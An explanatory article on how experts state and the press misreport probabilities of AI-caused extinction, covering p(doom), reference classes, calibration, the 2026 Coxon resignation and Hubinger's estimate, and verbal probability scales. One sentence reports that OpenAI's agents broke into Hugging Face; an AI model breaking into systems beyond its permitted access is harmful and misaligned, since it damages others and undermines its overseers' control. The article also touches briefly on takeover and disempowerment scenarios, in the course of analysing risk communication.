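# Communicating Probabilities and Deep Uncertainty about AI Catastrophe to the Public

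## What a stated chance of AI catastrophe means

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. When they say so in public, they often give a probability and sometimes a date. Others in the field put the chance close to zero, and some think nobody can defend any number. Telling the public about such a danger is a problem in risk communication, the study of how experts describe hazards and how listeners interpret them. AI is a difficult case because the experts face deep uncertainty, meaning that they cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes or cannot justify the ones they give.

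A stated chance of AI catastrophe is usually called p(doom). It is the probability a speaker gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, people include different outcomes under "doom", and there is no standard method for calculating the figure. Each person estimates it by weighing factors such as how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to make it do what its makers intend, and how well governments will cope.

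To check or act on the statement "There is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone," a listener would need to know what event the speaker has in mind, when it would happen by, what assumptions the estimate depends on, and what sort of thing the 10 percent measures.

### Event, deadline and conditions

Taken literally, "kills everyone" means extinction, but speakers often mean something broader. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from two other outcomes. One is irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people may survive but can never restore a viable civilization. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives, perhaps in material comfort, but loses its influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it.

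The arguments for extinction and disempowerment differ. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption therefore does little by itself to show that it could cause extinction. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people gradually handed over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back.

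Predicting a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss short of extinction, is a weaker claim still, and forecasters have to choose a threshold for it. A large forecasting tournament in 2022 defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so its definition of extinction included outcomes with some survivors.

People who skip these definitions can disagree without knowing what they disagree about. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay against the term, illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice puts her p(doom) at 90 percent, counting disempowerment as doom. Bob puts his at 5 percent because he takes "doom" to mean everyone dying. He is also 95 percent confident that disempowerment will happen, but he accepts it as a consequence of building AI. Alice leaves believing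 that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, so they never discuss their actual disagreement, which is whether AI is worth building if it leads to disempowerment.

Looser phrases that include outcomes other than extinction don't help much. Sebastian Benthall, who builds software for modelling societies of people and machines, asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) which outcomes could possibly be as bad as extinction. He also raised a problem with the word "AI". In one common story, AI makes it cheaper to design a deadly virus, and the virus does the killing. A speaker who counts this as AI killing everyone will give a higher number than one who attributes it to biological weapons, even if both expect the same things to happen.

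A stated chance of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. King found people using p(doom) for death within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, and at any time in the indefinite future. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 1 percent over the next decade, while a 10 percent chance per decade compounds to about 65 percent over a century. The risk need not be constant. Someone might expect nearly all of it to fall in the few years after machines overtake people, but then the listener needs to know which years those are.

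The same opinion about AI catastrophe can be stated as different numbers, depending on whether the probability is conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens. For example, the chance that a die lands on 1 is one in six, but given that it lands on an odd number, the chance is one in three. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) this century, and a 20 percent chance that it kills everyone if they do. If no less capable AI could kill everyone, the overall probability that AI does so is half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. The speaker could honestly report either 10 or 20 percent. A listener who hears only the overall probability cannot tell whether the speaker doubts that superintelligence will be built or doubts that it would be dangerous, which are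 separate disputes with separate evidence.

A more careful speaker might say, "I think there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by 2100 because of AI, allowing for the precautions I expect people to take." This specifies the event, the deadline and most of the conditions. Few people talk this way in interviews, presumably because it takes longer.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

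Explaining what the 10 percent measures is harder, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries. In practice, people mostly rely on two answers.

On one view, a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. In GBH's *pop quiz 20 percent chance of rain do you need an umbrella* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a 20 percent chance of rain could mean that rain followed on 200 of 1,000 past days with similar weather. On the other view, a probability is subjective, a number from 0 to 1 expressing how strongly someone expects an event.

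Interpreting a probability as a frequency is a problem when the event cannot be repeated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, for which the frequency of heads is either 1 or 0, however fair the coin. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability by long-run frequency, therefore held that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning. Human extinction can also happen only once, so its frequency will turn out to be 0 or 1, and a speaker who gives it a 10 percent chance cannot be reporting that frequency.

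Some philosophers interpret the probability of a one-off event as a propensity, a physical tendency of the situation, like a radium atom's tendency to decay. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* applies this idea to the 2016 American presidential election. If Hillary Clinton had some objective chance of winning, a betting market that moved from 60 to 80 percent within a week that summer was not measuring it very well, since the real chance could hardly have changed so fast. The difficulty is worse for AI, because nobody has a way to measure humanity's propensity to die out, whereas physicists can measure radium's propensity to decay by observing many atoms.

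A bare 10 percent for extinction is a subjective probability, which can be defined fairly exactly in terms of bets. Someone's probability for an event is 10 percent if 10 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This definition somewhat constrains the numbers a person can give. Suppose a speaker gives 10 percent to extinction, 15 percent to disempowerment without extinction, and only 20 percent to one or the other. An opponent could sell this speaker the two separate tickets for 25 cents and buy the combined one for 20. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the speaker loses 5 cents. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and it can't be made against someone whose probabilities obey the ordinary rules of addition. But the rules don't determine which probabilities to start with, so one person can give extinction 1 percent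 and another 90 percent, and both can be consistent.

Someone who bets that the world will end cannot collect if they win. People have made such bets anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain stood to win a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person would consider fair, whether or not anyone bets. But there may be no single fair price. For a bet that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens, someone might pay at most 2 cents as a buyer and accept no less than 30 cents as a seller. If that person states the chance as "10 percent", the single figure hides how uncertain they are.

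Each expert in a group has their own subjective probability, and reports usually summarize these. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five experts give 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 15 percent.

### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who wants a frequency has to choose a reference class, the set of similar cases to count. There is no rule for choosing one. A philosophy professor's estimated chance of living to 80 depends on whether he counts men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surnames. People use at least three reference classes for AI, and the resulting estimates differ greatly.

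One way to estimate the chance that a new technology will cause human extinction is to count how often past technologies have done so. Critics have called many technologies dangerous, but none has caused extinction. The probability for the next one still need not be zero. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so no extinctions from 50 technologies gives a chance of 1 in 52, about 2 percent, for the next. No extinctions from 1,000 technologies gives about 0.1 percent. The estimate therefore depends on whether the list includes only major technologies, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, or also minor ones, such as the zip fastener. The record is also biased, because if one of those technologies had killed everyone, nobody would be left to do the counting.

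The class of species that met a more capable one looks much worse. Benthall reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". People control whether chickens live or die, but chickens are also among the most numerous birds on Earth, so the example supports a high probability of disempowerment and a low probability of extinction. The dodo would support a high probability of both. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an AI system is enough like a rival species to belong in this class.

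A third reference class is past predictions that the world would end. There have been many, and all have been wrong so far, which shows how readily people make them. But this class groups forecasts by their conclusion and ignores the reasons behind them, so a preacher's prophecy counts the same as an engineer's forecast based on test results. It is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to count a prediction of human extinction that came true.

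The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the choice of class, and people tend to choose the one that suits them. King complains of opponents who dismiss p(doom) as made up, yet always find a base rate (the frequency in some class) for events about which they already have a hunch, and reject all other base rates as speculation. The complaint applies equally to a pessimist who immediately chooses the chicken as the comparison. A speaker who says "10 percent, judging by what has happened to less capable species" at least tells listeners which comparison they can dispute.

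### What people hear in a chance of rain

Most speakers don't specify a reference class, so listeners supply their own. The best-known evidence comes from a study of weather forecasts, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, in which Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities in autumn 2002. They chose cities whose residents had different levels of experience with probabilities in forecasts. New Yorkers had been getting them since 1965, people in Amsterdam since 1975 and Berliners since the late 1980s. In Milan they appeared only on the internet, and in Athens the mass media did not use them.

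Each participant imagined a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and chose the most and least appropriate of three readings: rain in 30 percent of the region, rain for 30 percent of the time, or rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10.

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' reading. In the four European cities, only between a third and a fifth did, and the most popular choice was "30 percent of the time". Europeans were also most likely to pick the meteorologists' reading, a percentage of days, as the least appropriate of the three; one person in Milan called it "most absurd". People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose correctly, with a correlation of 0.2.

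The respondents then explained the forecast in their own words, and some applied the percentage to things that the researchers had not offered as options. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain. A woman in Berlin thought of 100 clouds, 30 of them black.

The exact shares are uncertain because the answer options evidently affect what people choose. When Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, in 1980, only 3 percent chose the time reading and 3 percent the area reading. Those respondents were mostly college students, and the other two options on their list were longer and more carefully worded. The misreading also did not change behaviour much in the later study. On average, people who held the days reading would take an umbrella at a 56 percent chance of rain, and those who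 held the region reading at 51 percent.

Both research teams agreed that people understood the "30 percent" well enough but were confused about what it was 30 percent *of*. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe the same confusion among a psychiatrist's patients. The psychiatrist used to tell them that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem, meaning that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients would have one. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

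People could misread a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the same ways. As in the region reading, they might think AI will kill a tenth of the population, mistaking a possible extinction for a certain catastrophe. Or, as in the meteorologists reading, they might think a tenth of AI experts expect extinction, which could seem natural to someone who has seen polls of experts. The rain study covered only rain, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are with AI.

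The remedy that Gigerenzer and colleagues propose for rain forecasts is harder to apply to extinction. They would add a sentence explaining that, of every 10 days given a 30% chance of rain, about 3 turn out wet. Nobody can say the same about extinction, because there are no comparable cases to count. A young woman in Athens offered a more adaptable explanation when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. A speaker could similarly say that, of 100 ways the future might go, AI kills everyone in 10. This conveys that extinction may well not happen, and that it would happen to everybody if it did. But the 100 futures exist only in the speaker's judgement, and an audience could easily mistake them for the output of a computer model.

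### Calibration

The one real reference class left is the forecaster's own forecasts, as the proposed sentence about rain suggests. Weather forecasters use both kinds of probability. Gigerenzer and colleagues quote a definition from two specialists, under which a forecaster who says 30 percent is indifferent between getting three dollars for sure and getting ten dollars if it rains. That is a subjective probability for one particular day, but meteorologists measure the accuracy of such forecasts over many days.

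A single outcome hardly tests a low probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, another gives 10 percent, and people are still alive in 2101. The first forecaster gave survival a 99 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so an observer who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the first by only about 52 to 48. Survival would be much stronger evidence against a forecaster who had given extinction a 90 percent chance. An observer who had trusted that forecaster and the 10 percent forecaster equally should now favour the 10 percent forecaster by nine to one. Extinction would have strongly favoured the higher forecasts, but nobody would be alive to draw that conclusion.

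Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 percent chance should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts. Out of 200 independent forecasts at 10 percent, around 20 should come true, but luck alone could easily make it 12 or 28. With only ten forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see none come true about a third of the time. Good calibration alone also doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

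Nobody can build up a record on extinctions, so the record has to come from other questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest with the 5,000-survivor threshold, allows a check of this sort. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in particular dangers and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Besides the chances of extinction they forecast many nearer events, and 38 of those questions had an answer by the middle of 2025. Over these the two groups did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI both groups expected too little. Language models beat their forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts, as the institute reported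 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

This is useful, but it is far from a test of anyone's p(doom). Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and errors on the AI questions tend to be correlated, because a single surprise about the pace of progress affects them all. Someone who underestimated how fast AI would improve has reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but a score on mathematics benchmarks is very little evidence about whether such AI would kill anybody.

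## How extinction odds became public, and what each number referred to

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by Tim Tyler, a programmer, on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking and the dangers of AI. For years the term was shorthand among the forum's readers and some AI researchers. A vague term does little harm in conversation, because either person can ask what the other means. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, answered questions from LessWrong about the risks of AI and gave a probability ranging from about 5 to 50 percent.

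Journalists picked up the term p(doom) in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about AI. An interviewer could ask any guest for a p(doom) and get an answer short enough for a headline. By December the New York Times was calling it a "morbid new statistic". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), an essay against such numbers, quotes the phrase.

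In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend), published probabilities for several outcomes. He gave about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20 percent chance that most people would die in that time. A week later the Independent, a British newspaper, ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Readers who took "doom" to mean most people dying saw a figure more than twice as high as Christiano's. The headline also left out his ten-year limit, which was unusual because it started when somebody built powerful AI.

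### The resignation and the reply

On the evening of 8 September 2026, California time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his first post, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his third, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026).

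Neither post contained a probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one 83 minutes after the first post. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) has his full text. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the probability of that at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

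Coxon described what other people believed was possible by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own probability that everyone would die by about September 2036.

Other employees also commented, though not all gave numbers. Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction, but that AI could go badly in a number of ways and humanity would be lucky to avoid them all.

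Coxon's first post spread much further than earlier resignations over AI safety. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million views on 10 September, and the counter had reached 169 million by the time Osterhout (2026) published *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* five days later. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about 6 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026).

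These figures overstate how many people saw the odds. X counts views, and one person can account for several. The posts about extinction also had far fewer views. On 10 September, Coxon's third post had 24 million and Hubinger's reply had 40 million. Much of the public must have heard about the 10 percent from journalists or other people's posts.

There are two main explanations for why the resignation reached so many people. paddo thinks it spread because current employees replied and confirmed what the departing one had said. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the public was readier to listen after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI announced a breakthrough in mathematics. Earlier resignations can't settle which explanation is right, because they had neither the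 confirmation nor the alarming summer. The timing can't settle it either, because Hubinger replied before most of the audience arrived.

### What Hubinger and Anthropic said next

Hubinger soon clarified that he thought the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, a Chinese news brief, included this clarification with the number.

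The 10 percent is still an unconditional probability after the clarification, because it allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in time. But if nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, Hubinger must think there is more than a 10 percent chance that it arrives within the decade, and more than a 10 percent chance that, if it does, it kills everyone within that period. The first chance could be 90 percent and the second 12 percent, or the reverse.

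Anthropic's official response was more guarded. The company cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in a statement to CBS, paddo reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. On 12 September he argued that slowing down might allow an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and that using that time for alignment could greatly reduce the risk that "something goes seriously wrong" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

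Amodei's argument for slowing down concerns how much the risk could fall and does not require him to say how high it is now. He also differed from Coxon on the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing the technology did not mean halting training.

### Blunder, marketing or campaign

Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

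If it was a blunder, the mistake was misjudging the audience. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard a safety official warning them about his own company's product, as if a Boeing safety official had warned passengers before takeoff. Forlini complained that Coxon's warning left people anxious and with no idea what to do about it. But Hinton and others had been giving figures similar to Hubinger's for years.

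Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they are telling investors that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented sums of money. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball likewise blamed the AI industry for imposing the story of extinction on everyone else. Benthall also raised the suspicion that the warnings are marketing, which the timing makes reasonable.

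Some evidence suggests that the warnings are sincere. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and he left before his first Anthropic shares vested. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, wrote that he would burn his own shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, although writing this didn't commit him to doing it. An admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence would also be unusual in an advertisement. But a sincere warning can still help sell shares, so the staff's sincerity doesn't fully answer Seymour.

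Others accused Coxon of running a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) described him as a long-standing believer in AI doom. Goertzel thinks that effective altruists, members of a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, helped him stage the resignation. There was certainly some planning, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic was promoting itself, since the campaign would have been directed against Anthropic.

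Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wrote that the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and invited senators to a briefing on the dangers. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell". Sanders was already drafting his bill, as paddo points out, so the episode brought it attention but did not prompt it.

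### How the claims changed in retelling

People who relied on news reports and commentary could easily have misunderstood Hubinger's claim. The most serious mistakes were about the deadline. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date to produce a forecast that neither man had made. Shendruk's critique quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later gives a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. paddo made nearly the same mistake, quoting the post accurately but summarizing it as "over 10% this decade". Presumably "the end of the decade" and "the next decade" are too easy to confuse.

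Moving the date from ten years out to the end of 2030 considerably raises the implied risk. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4 percent chance by the end of 2030, while a 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over ten years. Hubinger probably doesn't think the danger is constant, because he expects it to come from systems that nobody has built yet. If so, the earlier date misrepresents him even more.

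Other writers changed the probability or added conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) drops the "more than" in its headline, which turns a lower limit into an estimate. Maxwell's summary also adds "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from Hubinger's post. The added phrase makes the 10 percent seem to assume that nobody takes precautions, so readers might conclude that the real risk is lower. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) used less alarming terms than those headlines and said that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which is true but would also be true of a one-in-a-billion chance.

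The word "could" causes a subtler problem. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and a BBC report both gave a probability for what AI "could" do. Taken literally, this is a 10 percent chance that AI will become *able* to kill everyone, which is much less alarming than a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone. Hubinger was partly responsible, because he wrote that AI "could" kill all humans and then that he thought "it" was above 10 percent.

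The danger with Coxon's claim was that people would drop the word "could" when repeating it. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worried that they would repeat the warning as a date. Predicting that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 is also a weaker claim than predicting that, by then, somebody will deploy it and it will defeat every safeguard and kill everyone. The sceptic Marcus (2026) titled his reply *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, which denies a stronger claim than Coxon made. The Associated Press instead softened the claim, reporting that some people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade.

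Coverage also distorted Hubinger's remarks about alignment. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted his phrase "not clearly on track to", which leaves open the possibility of being on track, but then paraphrased it as not being on a path to a plan at all. The headline on Fortune's copy of the Associated Press story misdescribed Coxon's career. It said he quit over what he saw in three years "at the lab", but he had joined Anthropic only in July and spent most of the three years at OpenAI.

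### Eight well-known figures

The same details are missing from many of the lists that circulate online, which usually give just a name and a percentage. With the details restored, eight of the best-known figures look like this:

| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None stated |
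| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (2024 and 2026) | 10–20% | Human extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX (2024) | About 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None stated | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer (2023) | About 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None for the catastrophe | None; allows for human-level AI not arriving |
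| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | More than 95% | Everyone dies | None stated | Somebody builds superintelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.99% | Destruction of human civilization | 100 years | None stated |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer (2024) | Less than 0.01% | AI wipes us out | None stated | None stated |

Only Hubinger and Yampolskiy give a deadline for the disaster itself, and their deadlines are 90 years apart. The estimates also refer to different events. Amodei's 25 percent was for things going "really, really badly", which could include extinction but doesn't have to. In a 2023 interview he had given 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, and he included people misusing AI and nations fighting over it. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10–25 percent,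 so her readers would think he meant extinction.

Bengio explained part of his reasoning to Australia's ABC News in July 2023. He gave a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or the people using it would then act against humanity on a large scale. The product is over 25 percent, so other considerations must have brought his estimate down to about 20. If he had reported only the chance of disaster given human-level AI, a list of estimates would show him at over 50 percent, making him look far more pessimistic than Hinton.

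Yudkowsky's position is conditional on someone building superintelligence, as the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows. Quoting "more than 95%" on its own leaves out that condition. Someone could accept his position completely and still give extinction a low probability if they expected governments to ban superintelligence and enforce the ban.

LeCun's estimate is hard to determine because he tends to use comparisons. His 0.01 percent figure usually appears with the claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. More recently, Scribner reports, he called any number a wild guess but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". By most estimates, nuclear war is much more likely than a civilization-ending asteroid, so the newer comparison allows for a much higher probability. Musk's figure varies between lists, with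 Axios reporting that he goes as high as 20 percent and Shendruk giving a range of 10 to 30 percent.

Such a list still shows that some people inside the field share the worry. Several people who helped create modern AI, or who run companies that build it, have put the chance of some enormous disaster at 10% or more. The list also shows how widely experts disagree, since Yampolskiy's figure is about 10,000 times LeCun's.

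Readers can't tell from the figures which speaker thinks extinction is most likely. Amodei's 25 percent is higher than Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, but it is the chance of things going really badly, and Amodei could consistently put the chance of everyone dying at only 3 percent. Averaging the figures would be worse, because the result would not be the probability of any particular event.

The speakers also don't represent AI researchers in general. Journalists ask famous people, and striking answers get repeated. The table can't include people who give no number, such as Wolfe, who works at OpenAI and says he doesn't know his probability of extinction. The date of an estimate also matters. Bengio gave his 20 percent in 2023, before most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026.

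The figures are also not independent, so a reader who treats Hinton, Musk and Hubinger as three separate sources for a figure of around 10 percent counts some of the same evidence more than once. When Musk gave his 10 to 20 percent in 2024, he said that he probably agreed with Hinton. Hinton said that year that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 after taking other people's opinions into account. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Four weeks later, on the BBC, he called Hubinger's 10 percent reasonable.

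## Words or numbers for likelihood

Many warnings about AI contain no number. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, and others call extinction unlikely, a real possibility or a serious risk. Likelihoods expressed in words like these are called verbal probabilities. People tend to prefer words when they give an estimate and numbers when they receive one. *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) describes a survey of 442 students in which 65 percent initially preferred to give likelihoods in words, while 70 percent preferred to receive them in numbers. About a third held both preferences. They found words easier and more natural, and numbers more precise.

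Institutions that publish many forecasts often try to combine the advantages of words and numbers by agreeing on a short list of phrases and giving each a range of probabilities. Without such a list, two people writing the same report can use "likely" for quite different probabilities, and readers have no way to tell.

### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other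 members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions. Their second scale started from the odds and had only five steps. Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted to ban "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". He accepted "could" as a substitute for "possible", but noted that analysts also used it to describe a mere capability. Hubinger's post could be read in either sense.

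Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the scale, and one accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted that many readers were poets too, and might miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose a phrase. He gave up on printing the scale in every estimate.

Other institutions have since adopted similar scales. NATO uses one for military intelligence. The best-known scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence in the evidence.

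| Kent | IPCC | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| – | Virtually certain: above 99% | – |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Very likely: above 90% | Highly likely: above 90% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: above 66% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: below 33% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Very unlikely: below 10% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
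| – | Exceptionally unlikely: below 1% | – |

Kent's scale has gaps, so it has no phrase for a 15 percent chance. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5 percent chance is unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely.

### What readers take the phrases to mean

A scale only works if readers adopt its definitions in place of their own. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) studied people's own definitions in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*. They showed participants pairs of spinners, each with a sector whose size represented a probability, and asked which spinner better fitted a phrase such as "doubtful", and by how much. People differed greatly in how they interpreted the phrases, but each person's interpretations were stable.

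Participants also gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could cover. Budescu and Wallsten report that a typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost impossible" and more than 50 points wide for "possible", so many of these phrases are vague even to a single reader. In a later experiment by the same psychologists, about two-thirds of people thought "unlikely" best fitted some middling-to-low probability, while a quarter thought it fitted better the closer the probability was to zero. People in that quarter may take "extinction is unlikely" to mean that it practically cannot happen.

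Official definitions help less than one might hope. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few slightly altered. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind in each sentence. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked, and the rest saw a range printed beside each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)".

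Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 percent, although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10 percent. Printing the range in the sentences lowered the median for "very unlikely" only to 17 percent. Readings at the top of the scale were too low, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 percent. Access to the table helped only a little.

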